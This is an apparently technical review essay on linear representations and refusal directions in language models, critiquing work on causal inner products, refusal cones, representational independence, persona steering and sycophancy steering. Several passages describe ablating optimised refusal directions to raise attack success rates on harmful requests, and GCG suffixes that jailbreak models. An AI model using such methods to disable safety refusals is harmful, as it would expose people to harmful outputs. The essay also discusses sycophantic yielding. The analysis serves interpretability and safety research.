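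Park and colleagues were surprised to find that the Euclidean inner product also made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal in LLaMA-2. It did worse than the causal inner product on some concepts, such as frequent→infrequent, which overlapped with many unrelated concepts. In Gemma-2B, the Euclidean inner product did not reflect the concepts' meanings, while the causal one still did. So how well Euclidean angles approximate causal ones depends on the model, even at the last layer.

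### The random-concept objection

Near-zero inner products support the theory only if they would not appear if the theory were false. Golechha and Nandi argued in 2024 that they would appear regardless, because even random concepts can become nearly orthogonal in a high-dimensional space. They tested this on Gemma-2B with code from a follow-up paper by Park's group, which applies the same whitening to categories such as animals and mammals.

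The critics first replaced the animal words with emotion words. The vectors for joy and sadness came out roughly orthogonal, although the critics expected them to point in opposite directions. This control is the least convincing, because the theory represents sad→happy by the difference between the two vectors and does not require the vectors themselves to be opposed. The critics then made up five nonsense categories, each containing about 100 unrelated objects, and found the same orthogonality. Finally, they replaced the trained token vectors with random ones, which encode no learned concepts, and the pattern persisted.

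Whitening explains much of this orthogonality. If the vectors had at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, whitening could make all token vectors orthogonal, and any two concepts built from different words would be orthogonal too. Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so whitening cannot make all their token vectors orthogonal, but random vectors in thousands of dimensions are already nearly orthogonal.

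Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, judge that the objection weakened the evidence for causal orthogonality. They also discuss a response from Park's group, which showed that for categories that contain one another, such as animal and mammal, the mammal vector minus the animal vector is nearly orthogonal to the animal vector. Lee and colleagues consider the contrast with random vectors largely trivial. If a random vector v replaces the animal vector, it is nearly orthogonal to the mammal vector m, so (m − v) · v is about −|v|² and cannot be zero.

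The objection undermines the inference from a near-zero inner product to causal separability. It does not affect the finding that word pairs for the same concept share a direction, because Park and colleagues compared those pairs with random ones under the same inner product.

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, accept that whitening can produce near-orthogonality and study the exceptions. They apply the causal inner product to 28 contrasts between languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Most contrasts without a language in common were nearly orthogonal, and the departures from orthogonality followed known relationships between languages. These departures are better evidence than the near-zero values, but some overlap comes from how the contrasts are constructed. If the average vectors for English, French and German were orthogonal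 and equally long, English→French and English→German would have a cosine of 0.5 just because both subtract the English vector. The same effect could explain part of the clustering of verb forms and language pairs in LLaMA-2.

### Whether the theory transfers to refusal

Park and colleagues prove their results only for the last layer and leave intermediate layers to future work. Lee and colleagues warn that these proofs do not justify claims about intermediate layers. Refusal directions act in middle layers, and later layers can mix them with other signals before the model applies the token vectors.

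Refusal also has no word pair that isolates it. A model can refuse with "I cannot", "Sorry" or "As an AI", and it can comply by just starting the answer. A pair such as ("Sorry", "Sure") would capture a difference in tone as well as refusal. Even simple pairs can be ambiguous. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, note that ("king", "queen") could stand for a change of gender, a change from words with k to words with q, or a change from one playing card to another.

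A deeper problem is that two refusal directions need not correspond to two concepts. Refusal and language are causally separable, because a model can refuse or comply in either French or English. But two mechanisms that both produce refusal affect the same output property, so the four combinations of their states don't correspond to four kinds of output. The theory gives each concept one token direction and one context direction, each unique up to length, so it doesn't allow two separate refusal directions of either kind.

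Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike them, Park and colleagues assume a one-to-one mapping from an output feature to a direction. They still borrow from Park and colleagues' theory to define a refusal direction. Adding more of the direction must steadily raise the probability of refusal, just as adding more of λ_W raises the probability of W. Ablating it must make the model answer harmful requests while preserving its behaviour on harmless ones. Preserving behaviour on harmless requests replaces the theory's requirement that every causally separable concept stay the same.

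They also take from Park and colleagues that Euclidean orthogonality does not justify conclusions about causal independence, although independent directions were almost orthogonal in the experiments. They treat both points as a reason to test orthogonal refusal directions by intervention, and keep the Euclidean inner product for their own measurements.

### An extension without word pairs

Nguyen and Leng remove the need for word pairs by estimating a concept's direction from pairs of contrasting prompts. They assume that each concept corresponds to a unit vector in an idealised space, which a linear map Ψ connects to the model's activations. They apply Ψ to the difference in activations for each prompt pair and scale the result to length 1. They then assume that these unit vectors scatter around the concept's true direction according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the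 bell curve for directions. The maximum-likelihood estimate, the direction that makes the observed differences most probable, is proportional to

Σ dᵢ / |Ψdᵢ|

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i. The difference-in-means direction is the same sum without the denominators, so pairs with large differences count for more in it.

If Ψ leaves vectors unchanged, the denominators are Euclidean lengths. If Ψ is the square root of Cov(γ), they are lengths under the causal inner product for context vectors. For truthfulness and for utility (which of two scenarios is better), the two versions gave directions close to each other and to the plain mean difference. Nguyen and Leng say this is because the token vectors of the LLaMA-2 chat models have a similar spread in most directions.

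Another reason for the agreement is that Ψ changes only how much each pair counts in the formula, so both versions are weighted sums of the same differences. Their agreement does not show that Euclidean and causal angles between different concepts agree.

The method could produce a refusal direction by using harmful and harmless prompts as the contrasting pairs. But Nguyen and Leng assume the idealised space rather than deriving it from the network's computation. Using the token covariance to compare two refusal directions in a middle layer would still need separate justification.

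### Inner products for middle layers

*The Information Geometry of Softmax*, whose authors include Park, Choe and Veitch, criticises their earlier approach for controlling logit differences, which are not probabilities. The gap between "king" and "King" can stay the same while both words lose probability to a third. The newer paper instead measures a small change δ in the context vector by its effect on the whole output distribution. For small δ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is approximately

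½ δᵀHδ, with H = Cov(γ | λ)

H is the Fisher information matrix, which is the covariance of the token vectors with each token weighted by its probability in the current context. Cov(γ) weights every token equally, so it equals H only when all tokens are equally likely.

H changes with the prompt, so two directions can be orthogonal on one prompt and not on another. For example, if the model is almost certain that the next word is "father" or "uncle", H contains almost no variation between male and female words.

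The paper uses this geometry to steer with a probe β. At each small step, it finds the change Δλ for which HΔλ is proportional to β. In Gemma-3-4B, this method changed unrelated probabilities less than adding β directly. Direct addition also often worked well when β was a difference in means between context vectors, which is reassuring for refusal experiments that use the same method. But the paper studies only the last layer, so the question remains open for intermediate layers.

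*FishBack* (2026) and *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) both extend the idea to a middle layer with the matrix

G = JᵀHJ

J describes how a small change in the middle-layer activation changes the final context vector. The product uᵀGv therefore compares the effects that small steps along u and v have on the output. At the last layer, J is the identity and G equals H, so *FishBack* includes the softmax geometry as a special case. G can also be degenerate, in which case a direction with no immediate effect on the output has length zero and its angle with other directions is undefined.

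G is the closest available counterpart to a causal inner product for refusal directions. But two refusal directions tend to have similar effects on the output, so G would make them nearly parallel. Suppose u and v are orthogonal in the Euclidean sense, J maps u to (1, 0) and v to (1, 0.1), and H is the identity. The cosine between u and v under G is then 0.995, whether they belong to one mechanism or two.

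Orthogonality under G also rules out only one source of interaction. Consider how the effect of a small step along u on a token's log-probability changes after a small step along v. For token y, the rate of change is

(γ(y) − m) · λ″(u, v) − uᵀGv

where m is the average token vector, weighted by current probabilities, and λ″(u, v) is the mixed second derivative of the final context vector. The λ″ term is nonzero when later layers combine the two signals nonlinearly, for instance by multiplying them in attention. It vanishes at the last layer, so there two directions that are orthogonal under H have additive effects on log-probabilities, for small steps. At a middle layer, orthogonality under G removes only the final term and leaves the λ″ term untouched.

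Both matrices describe small steps and a single next token, but directional ablation can remove a large component at every layer, and a refusal usually runs over many tokens.

### Coordinate changes that preserve a model's function

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) generalises the argument that output probabilities do not determine angles. If a change to the weights preserves a model's function but alters a quantity computed from its activations, that quantity is a property of the particular weights, not of the function. Whether an angle can change in this way depends on where in the network researchers measure it.

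The angles between queries, or between keys, can change without affecting the model's output. An attention head computes a query vector at one token and a key vector at another, and their inner product determines how much the first token attends to the second. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose can change the angles within each set, but it preserves every query-key inner product, just as in the softmax layer.

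Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, which restricts the permitted coordinate changes. The remaining changes can still stretch some pairs of coordinates more than others, so angles remain arbitrary. Yao and colleagues suggest comparing two keys by the average squared change in attention score when one replaces the other. These coordinate changes do not affect that average.

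The query-key change takes place entirely inside the attention head, so it doesn't affect activations in the residual stream or rule out using angles to compare refusal directions there. Normalisation gives a reason to take Euclidean angles in the stream seriously. RMSNorm divides by the Euclidean length, so an arbitrary invertible change to the stream's coordinates would generally alter the model's output, even with compensating changes to the weight matrices. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, and the weight matrices can compensate for it once they absorb the learned normalisation factors. Park and colleagues reach a different conclusion for token vectors because they treat the context vectors as free to transform and leave aside the layers that produce them.

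The choice of inner product also affects ablation. Yao and colleagues observe that computing a difference in means requires no inner product. Directional ablation does require one. With an inner product given by M, the operation becomes

x′ = x − r (rᵀMx) / (rᵀMr)

This is an oblique projection with writing vector r and a reading vector proportional to Mr. Choosing an inner product therefore means choosing a reading vector for every writing vector. Ordinary ablation sets M to the identity, so the two vectors coincide.

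Even when the angle between two directions is well defined, it may not show whether they are causally independent. In toy network 1, r and v stay at 90 degrees under any rotation of the residual stream, but ablating v still changes what the layer writes along r.

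## Orthogonal refusal directions that affect each other

Later layers can make orthogonal directions affect each other. Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether this happens with refusal directions in real models, after finding refusal cones. A refusal cone is the set of all combinations of several orthogonal directions with non-negative weights, where every combination controls refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

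The search for a cone required the directions that span it to be orthogonal so that it would not return the same direction twice. Orthogonality does not show whether the directions belong to separate mechanisms. Sutter and colleagues suggest that two directions are generally independent if they concern unrelated features of the training data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number. Two refusal directions cannot meet that condition because both concern refusal, so the only way to find out whether they are independent is to test how the model processes them.

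### Finding a refusal direction by optimisation

Wollschläger and colleagues find refusal directions with their algorithm, Refusal Direction Optimization (RDO). It starts from a random unit vector r and keeps the model's weights fixed. Each step computes three losses, which shrink as r gets closer to producing the desired behaviour. It then uses gradient descent on r to lower their weighted sum, and rescales r to length 1.

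| Intervention | Prompts | Desired result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add r at one layer | Harmless | The model refuses | 0.2 |
| Ablate r at every layer | Harmful | The model answers | 1 |
| Ablate r at every layer | Harmless | The output probabilities stay the same | 1 |

A direction can cause refusal without refusal depending on it, so the first two losses are not interchangeable. In Llama 3 8B, training for both ablation and addition gave directions whose ablation produced an ASR above 80 percent. Training for addition without ablation gave a direction whose ablation produced an ASR of only about 20 percent.

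Optimised directions work about as well as difference-in-means (DIM) directions and do less damage. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the optimised direction gave an attack success rate of 79.9 percent, compared with 78.6 percent for DIM. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 55.8 to 51.4 percent with the optimised direction and to 47.8 percent with DIM.

To study interactions, the researchers also required r to be orthogonal to the DIM direction, v. One way to enforce this is to subtract r's projection onto v after each step. They used such a procedure, Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, to keep the directions of a cone orthogonal to each other.

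The orthogonality constraint rules out v itself but not directions that work by changing what later layers write along v. The training targets may even favour such directions. The researchers generated the target answers by ablating v and the target refusals by adding v, so they trained r to reproduce the effects of intervening on v. They acknowledge that using the same targets for every direction may limit how distinct the resulting mechanisms are. An interaction between r and v therefore shows that orthogonal refusal directions can affect each other, but not how common this is.

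### The ablation experiment

The main experiment used Gemma 2 2B and 128 harmful instructions from the validation set. The researchers ran the model normally, then with v ablated, then with r ablated. At every layer, they measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the direction they had not ablated, and compared it with the normal run.

Ablating r lowered the cosine with v in the later layers, and ablating v lowered the cosine with r. The paper plots these drops but gives no numerical estimates of them.

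The researchers repeated the measurement on two more models, using harmful instructions from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. They report that ablating orthogonal refusal directions "greatly influenced" the DIM direction in these models too, so the interaction is not limited to one model or one set of prompts. Because of this interaction, they proposed representational independence as a stricter criterion than orthogonality.

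### What could lower the cosine

The most direct explanation is that later layers read one direction and write the other, as in toy network 1. Ablation at every layer interrupts this. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) gives the equivalent edit to the weights, which for v replaces every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

W′ = W − v vᵀW

The edit changes what components can write but not which directions they read. A component that normally reads v and writes r therefore remains in place, but there is no v for it to read. This can explain the drops in both directions only if the model also contains a component that reads r and writes v.

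A common cause cannot explain the effect of ablating v on r if the signal they share has no component along v. An early layer might detect harm and lead later layers to write both r and v. The components along r and v would then be correlated across prompts, but ablating v would leave the early signal intact, and later layers would still write r.

A shared signal can explain the result if it overlaps with both directions. In a made-up example, r = (1, 0, 0), v = (0, 1, 0), and the third coordinate holds unrelated content. The harm signal lies along u = (1, 1, 0)/√2. A layer measures the stream's component along u and adds the same amount back, which doubles the signal.

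| | Stream before the layer | Cosine with r | Stream after the layer | Cosine with r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | (2, 2, 10) | 0.192 | (4, 4, 10) | 0.348 |
| Ablate v before and after the layer | (2, 0, 10) | 0.196 | (3, 0, 10) | 0.287 |

Ablating v removes half of what the layer reads, so the layer writes less along r. Ablating r has the same effect on v. Although the two directions are orthogonal and ablating either one reduces the other's expression, they are parts of one signal that a single layer amplifies.

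Normalisation alone cannot explain a drop in the cosine, because shortening the stream raises it, here from 0.192 to 0.196 before the layer. A drop requires a change in what later layers write. They might write less along r or more along other directions, and the latter would lengthen the stream and lower the cosine without changing r · x. Measuring r · x as well as the cosine would distinguish the two.

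The drop could also result from the loss of refusal rather than cause it. Ablating either direction makes the model more likely to answer, and by the late layers the last token's activation reflects what the model is about to write. The DIM direction separates prompts that the model usually refuses from prompts it usually answers. Once the model has switched to answering, its late-layer activations might therefore contain less of the DIM direction, even if this change has no further effect on refusal.

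The experiment rules out rescaling and an untouched common cause as complete explanations. The result could still come from two mechanisms that influence each other, one mechanism spread over both directions, or a late change that follows from lost refusal. Restoring v to its normal strength in the later layers while r stays ablated would help distinguish these. If refusal returned, r would probably act at least partly through v, although adding v can also cause refusal by itself.

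The experiment also measures expression rather than effects on refusal, so it does not test whether the two directions affect refusal independently. A drop in v's cosine does not show how much that drop reduced refusal, or whether ablating v has a smaller effect once r is gone.

### Interactions among other refusal directions

*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* offers separate evidence that orthogonal directions can influence a dominant refusal direction. The study gave Llama 3.1 8B additional safety training, fitted a linear map from the activations before training to those after it, and split the change at each layer into orthogonal components ranked by size.

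An attribution method traced the largest component at layer 25 back to components at layer 14. The largest layer-14 component had a relevance score of 0.517, and three smaller ones scored −0.108, 0.094 and 0.086. The component with the negative score responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical", which often appear in jailbreaks. Components within a layer are orthogonal to each other, but a layer-14 component need not be orthogonal to the layer-25 one, so some of this influence could come from direct overlap.

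The researchers also suppressed most of the smaller components, sparing any that correlated strongly with harmfulness. This lowered refusal, even though it moved the activations' projection on the largest component further from its values on harmless prompts. That shift alone would have suggested more refusal, so a change in a direction's expression can be a poor guide to the change in behaviour.

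The effect of ablating a direction can also depend on the layer. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B-IT into two parts. Strengthening the content-safety part produces language about unsafe content, while strengthening the other produces deflections in which the model comments on itself or the conversation. Ablation separated the two most clearly at layer 20. At layer 31, ablating the content-safety part also affected self-reference prompts (estimated effect 0.65, interval 0.05 to 1.35).

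The paper favours the explanation that there are two distinct circuits, rather than two classifiers that feed a shared refusal stage. It attributes the spillover to layer 31's role in producing the language of refusals. But if both circuits depend on the same late layer to produce the wording of a refusal, they share at least that stage. The interval nearly includes zero, so the size of the spillover is uncertain.

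### Persona and refusal

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) measured effects on refusal directly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their compliant persona direction is the mean activation under instructions to answer fully minus the mean under instructions to withhold information. They computed the refusal direction from 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts.

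The cosine between the two directions at layer 20 was −0.180 in Llama and −0.279 in Qwen. Zhong and Li describe the directions as approximately orthogonal. They added the persona direction at layer 20 on 313 harmful prompts and combined this with other interventions.

| Intervention | Refusal rate, Llama | Refusal rate, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Add persona at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
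| Add persona, and add refusal at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Add persona, and add refusal at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Add persona, and add refusal at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Add persona, then ablate it at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Add persona, then ablate it at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Add persona, then ablate a random direction at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li rely most on their finding that ablating the persona direction at layer 20 restored Llama's refusal rate to 96.8 percent. But this recovery is expected, because the ablation immediately removes what they just added at the same layer. Ablating at layer 18 had almost no effect, which is also expected because layer 18 comes before the addition.

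Removing the added persona signal at layer 22 is more informative because two layers have already processed it by then. Removal there still restores most of the lost refusal in Llama and all of it in Qwen, while removal at layer 24 restores much less. Much of the persona's influence therefore depends on what layers 23 and 24 do while the signal is present. The random-direction control makes it unlikely that general disturbance caused the recovery.

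Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a refusal signal but that the persona direction stops the late layers from expressing it. The interventions do not establish this, because the persona direction could instead weaken the refusal signal itself, and adding refusal at layer 22 would then restore it. Tracking the refusal direction's strength at each layer, as Wollschläger and colleagues did, would help decide between the two explanations.

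The result of adding refusal at layer 14 is hard to interpret. In Llama, one safety classifier judged 98.1 percent of the resulting responses unsafe, but another judge found almost no harmful information in them. Zhong and Li suggest that early addition may introduce a separate failure, and they do not base their main claim on this result. Adding the persona alone made Llama comply with some requests, but 56.2 percent of its responses were neither refusals nor harmful answers, and such responses were typically incoherent or off topic.

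Zhong and Li also argue that the small cosines rule out direct cancellation, in which adding the persona vector subtracts from the refusal component. But small cosines alone cannot rule this out, because the size of the addition matters as well as the angle. They added the persona vector at three times a reference length, which lowers the component along the refusal direction by 3 × 0.180 = 0.54 reference lengths in Llama and by 0.84 in Qwen. Whether that is enough to suppress refusal depends on how strong the component was initially. Ablating the persona direction at layer 22 also undoes this subtraction, so the recovery does not rule out cancellation either. A better test would add only the part of the persona vector that is orthogonal to the refusal direction, which none of their 11 conditions does.

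The labels "persona" and "refusal" also suggest more separation than the method provides. The instructions for the non-compliant persona include "Refuse to share any substantive information". The persona direction is therefore partly a contrast between answering and refusing, and the opposite direction may be another refusal direction. The study shows that two directions with low cosine similarity can both control refusal, and that the influence of one depends on later layers. It doesn't show that a mechanism for personality controls a separate mechanism for refusal.

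### Orthogonalising two steering vectors

Some steering methods make vectors orthogonal to reduce interference. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) claims that two features can be changed independently only if their directions are orthogonal, but toy network 2 is a counterexample. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) transforms the activation space so that the vectors for related attributes, such as coordination and power, become orthogonal before steering. According to that paper, steering along one of two nearly orthogonal vectors should have little effect on the other.

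Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested orthogonalisation on two ways a model changes its answer. Unsupported yielding is abandoning a correct answer because the user objects without giving evidence, and rational updating is correcting a wrong answer after receiving evidence. A useful intervention would reduce unsupported yielding without harming rational updating.

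They computed a steering vector for each behaviour from the average change in activations after the user's objection or the evidence. Averaged over layers, the cosine between the two vectors ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across four models and four datasets. They then subtracted from each vector its projection onto the other and compared steering on TruthfulQA before and after.

The comparison covered 36 settings: four models, three places to intervene (the residual stream, attention heads and MLP neurons), and three choices of vector. Ma and colleagues call a setting selective if yielding does not increase and updating improves whether the evidence comes as a reference note or the user presents it as their own view.

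| Vector used for steering | Selective settings with original vectors | Selective settings after orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding only | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Updating only | 1 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Both | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Total | 5 of 36 | 10 of 36 |

All of the net gain in selectivity comes from steering with the updating vector alone. This is consistent with a reduction in direct overlap, because the original updating vector also pushed activations along the yielding vector. Steering with both vectors, where interference matters most, did not become more selective.

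The procedure makes each adjusted vector orthogonal to the other's original, but not to the other adjusted vector. For unit vectors y and u with cosine c, it gives y − cu and u − cy. Their inner product is −c(1 − c²), and each has squared length 1 − c², so their cosine is −c. If the original cosine is 0.58, the new one is −0.58. The joint condition therefore does not test a pair of orthogonal vectors. Adjusting only one vector would have produced such a pair.

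The improvement is also fragile. The 120 test questions are split by whether each model initially answered them correctly, so a gain of 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points in updating amounts to one question. In seven of the ten settings that were selective after orthogonalisation, at least one of the two updating gains was that small. Three of the five settings that were selective before orthogonalisation stopped being selective.

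The two behaviours may share later computation even without direct overlap. On TruthfulQA, Ma and colleagues ranked MLP neurons by their estimated contribution to each behaviour. Depending on the model, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons were the same for both. Orthogonalising the vectors does not change how these neurons respond.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) steered features for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Most features tracked only one of these concepts, and the effects of steering different features rarely interacted. But steering a single feature often changed several concepts in the output.

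## Representational independence under ablation

Wollschläger and colleagues proposed representational independence (RepInd) after finding that orthogonal refusal directions weaken each other. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one does not change how strongly the model expresses the other. The researchers then searched for refusal directions that meet this criterion.

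### The definition

Let λ and μ be two directions and x(l) the activation at layer l in a normal run. Write x(l | μ ablated) for the activation at the same layer when a researcher ablates μ. The directions are representationally independent with respect to the activations x in a set of layers L if, for every layer l in L,

cos(x(l), λ) = cos(x(l | μ ablated), λ)

cos(x(l), μ) = cos(x(l | λ ablated), μ)

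The definition covers any two directions, whether or not they affect refusal. During the search, other losses make the directions control refusal.

The condition depends on which activations are tested, so a pair of directions can pass on one prompt or token and fail on another. It also depends on L, which the researcher chooses, because a pair that passes in the first ten layers may fail in the twentieth.

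Each layer receives an activation without μ, and the ablation runs again after the layer adds its output, so no layer can restore μ for later layers. By layer 20, the activation reflects 20 layers of processing without μ, which lets the test detect influence that passes through several intermediate steps. The formula ablates only once per layer, which leaves a small gap because a layer's attention could write μ and the same layer's MLP could read it before the next ablation.

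Both equations require exact equality, so a rise in the cosine counts as a failure just as a fall does. A pair of directions also fails if only one influences the other. Toy network 1 fails because ablating v changes what the layer writes along r, even though no layer reads r and writes v.

### Training for independence

To find such directions, Wollschläger and colleagues added a term to the loss of their optimisation algorithm, RDO. For a new direction r and an existing direction v, the term is the average over layers of

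[cos(x(l), r) − cos(x(l | v ablated), r)]² + [cos(x(l), v) − cos(x(l | r ablated), v)]²

They multiply it by 200, while the other losses have weights of 1 or less. Squared differences between cosines are small. A fall from 0.3 to 0.2, for example, contributes 0.01 before weighting and 2 after. When r has to be independent of several directions, the loss sums the terms for all of them.

The loss term covers only the first 90 percent of layers, because applying it close to the output constrained the model's output too much. In a 32-layer model such as Llama 3 8B, this leaves out the last three or four layers, so two directions with a low loss can still interact there without penalty.

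The term also uses only harmful instructions, so the researchers did not train for independence on harmless requests. They took the instructions from SALAD-Bench, a collection of harmful prompts from many sources, but left out its multilingual source.

The paper describes the loss in two ways. In the main text, the loss penalises changes in cosine at the last token, but in the appendix it averages them over the tokens in the harmful instruction. The difference matters because the last token of a prompt normally belongs to the chat template, and the model starts its answer from there. Averaging over a 20-token instruction also gives each token a twentieth of the weight, so a large change at one token could have little effect on the loss.

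Finally, results varied a lot between training runs. For each new direction, the researchers trained five candidates and kept the one with the lowest refusal score on validation prompts. This selects for the effect on refusal rather than for independence, so it may favour less independent candidates if the two goals conflict.

### What the search found

The search began with the difference-in-means (DIM) direction and added five directions one at a time. Each had to be representationally independent (RepInd) of DIM and of every direction already found. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either the DIM direction or a RepInd direction barely changed the other's cosine similarity with the activations.

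Wollschläger and colleagues then ablated each direction separately in several models and measured the attack success rate (ASR) on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests. They report that ablating several of the directions gave a significantly higher ASR than a random vector did. But the independent directions were weaker than DIM. The first one had an ASR of roughly 36 percent in the model they examined further, while DIM directions reached 53 to 80 percent across the paper's seven models.

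The random-vector comparison is a more demanding test in some models than in others. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, a 2026 paper, reports that ablating up to ten random directions left refusal rates unchanged in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. In the smaller Qwen 3 1.7B, ablating random directions raised the attack success rate from 22 to 45 percent. If ablating a direction reduces refusal more than ablating a random one, general disturbance cannot be the whole explanation. But this does not show that the model ordinarily uses the direction, because the researchers optimised their directions to suppress refusal and did not optimise the random ones.

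The ASR fell as the search continued. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that the extra constraints may make the optimisation harder, or that models may have only a limited number of directions that contribute independently to refusal. The published results fit both explanations. By the fifth direction, the loss contains five independence terms, each weighted at 200, while the terms that reward control over refusal keep their original weights. Repeating the fifth search with the total independence weight held at 200 would show how much of the fall comes from this imbalance.

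Redundancy could also keep the ASR low, because a backup can still make the model refuse when only one mechanism is ablated at a time. A low ASR for a late direction is therefore weak evidence that its mechanism is unimportant.

The researchers also tested whether a prompt can change the first independent direction. They used GCG, which optimises an adversarial suffix, to train suffixes to make the model start with a compliant answer and to reduce its expression of the direction. The suffixes greatly reduced the cosine similarity between the direction and the activations, and jailbroke the model 36 percent of the time.

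This shows that input text can move activations along the direction. But the training also rewarded compliance directly, so the jailbreaks may have worked through another mechanism. A suffix trained only to reduce the direction's expression would better test whether that reduction causes compliance.

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that "functionally distinct internal mechanisms" drive refusal, based on these results and a higher ASR when they ablated several directions together. The RepInd condition alone cannot support that conclusion, because it measures how strongly activations express a direction, not what the direction does.

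### Orthogonal directions that fail the definition

The definition also gives the wrong answer for a very simple network, one whose layers write nothing, so the activation stays the same throughout. Suppose r and v are exactly orthogonal and the activation has a cosine of 0.3 with each. Neither direction can influence the other, because no computation connects them.

Ablating v leaves the component along r unchanged but shortens the activation to √(1 − 0.3²) = 0.954 of its original length. The cosine with r therefore rises from 0.300 to 0.314, so the pair fails the test for representational independence. In this network, orthogonal directions pass the test only if the activation is orthogonal to at least one of them.

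A small overlap between r and v can cancel the effect of the shortening. Let c be the cosine between r and v, and let a and b be the activation's cosines with r and v. If the activation has length 1, ablating v leaves a component of a − bc along r and a length of √(1 − b²). The first equation in the definition then becomes

(a − bc) / √(1 − b²) = a

Solving for c gives

c = a(1 − √(1 − b²)) / b = ab / (1 + √(1 − b²))

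When b is small, the denominator on the right is close to 2, so c is roughly ab/2. When a and b are both 0.3, the exact value is 0.046.

| Activation's cosine with r and with v | Cosine with r after ablating v, if r and v are orthogonal | Cosine between r and v needed to pass | Angle between r and v needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.101 | 0.005 | 89.7° |
| 0.3 | 0.314 | 0.046 | 87.4° |
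| 0.5 | 0.577 | 0.134 | 82.3° |
| 0.7 | 0.980 | 0.286 | 73.4° |

In the 0.3 row, ablating v reduces both the activation's length and its component along r by 4.6 percent, so the cosine stays the same. The pair that does not interact therefore fails the definition, while a pair in which ablating v directly removes some of r meets it.

The second equation, for ablating r, requires

c = ab / (1 + √(1 − a²))

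If a and b are both nonzero, the two equations give the same value of c only when a and b have the same absolute value. For example, when a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, one equation gives c = 0.051 and the other gives c = 0.054, so no pair of directions satisfies both exactly.

The required overlap c also depends on the activation, but two fixed directions have a single, fixed cosine between them. If a prompt's activation has a cosine of 0.1 with both directions, c must be 0.005. If both cosines are 0.3, c must be 0.046. Two directions therefore cannot be exactly independent across many prompts except in special cases, and in practice "representationally independent" means that ablating one direction changes the activation's cosine with the other only slightly.

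The training loss penalizes the small changes caused by shortening much less than it penalizes strong interactions. For the orthogonal pair with cosines of 0.3, the two squared changes add up to 0.0004, or 0.08 after weighting. If each ablation instead halved the other direction's cosine, from 0.3 to 0.15, the weighted loss would be 9.

In a network whose layers leave the activation unchanged, the definition requires r and v to be nearly orthogonal when the activation's cosines with both are moderate. In a real network, it also requires that later layers not carry influence from one direction to the other. Directions with a larger overlap could satisfy the definition only if later layers compensated for what the ablation removed, by the right amount at every layer in L.

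### Why use a cosine at all?

Replacing the cosine with the inner product r · x would remove the problem in the simple network. Orthogonal directions would always pass the test there, and overlapping directions would fail whenever the activation had a component along the ablated direction.

The argument for using the cosine is that layers read the residual stream only after normalisation, so a component that reads along r receives roughly the cosine. On this view, the rise from 0.300 to 0.314 is a real change because the next layer receives a signal about 5 percent stronger.

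The change may also be largest on harmful prompts, where the refusal direction is strongest. Rushing and Nanda explain that the outputs of different components are often correlated, so removing one that aligns with the rest of the residual stream considerably reduces the stream's norm. They expect a larger reduction when the removed component contributes strongly to the prediction, and the same could be true of a refusal direction.

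The defence is only partly convincing. Shortening the activation strengthens every direction orthogonal to v equally, so this effect is poor evidence that r and v share a mechanism. The cosine also only approximates what a layer reads, because the normalisation includes learned factors and a component may read a feature along a different vector from r.

Researchers can separate rescaling from other influences by holding the normalisation values fixed, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* did in GPT-2 small. Fixing these values without ablating anything barely changed the output, with logits staying within 0.001 of the originals. A similar test on refusal directions would show whether the directions still interact once rescaling is removed.

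### What the definition leaves out

Two directions that do not interact under ablation can still interact under addition. Suppose a layer writes ReLU(v · x − 5) along r, so it writes nothing unless v · x exceeds 5. On harmful prompts where v · x is 2, the layer writes nothing, and ablating v does not change that. Adding 10 units of v raises v · x to 12, and the layer then writes 7 along r.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats ablation as one point on a scale of intervention sizes. Setting a component to zero is a different dose from setting it to its dataset average. The paper cites earlier work that copied activations between runs and found that interactions grew in proportion to the size of the change. A result for one dose may therefore not hold for a larger one.

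Mueller and colleagues tested independence by steering instead, and found that steering one concept often changed others. The results were similar even when they raised the correlation between concepts in the training data to 0.9. Their test is broader than RepInd because it checks a range of concepts, but it measures them with a probe, which also does not show what the model will do.

A neuron may connect two directions only on some inputs, so directions that are independent on harmful English instructions may not be independent on harmless requests or in other languages. The loss also uses only prompts, although a model produces its refusal token by token in its answer.

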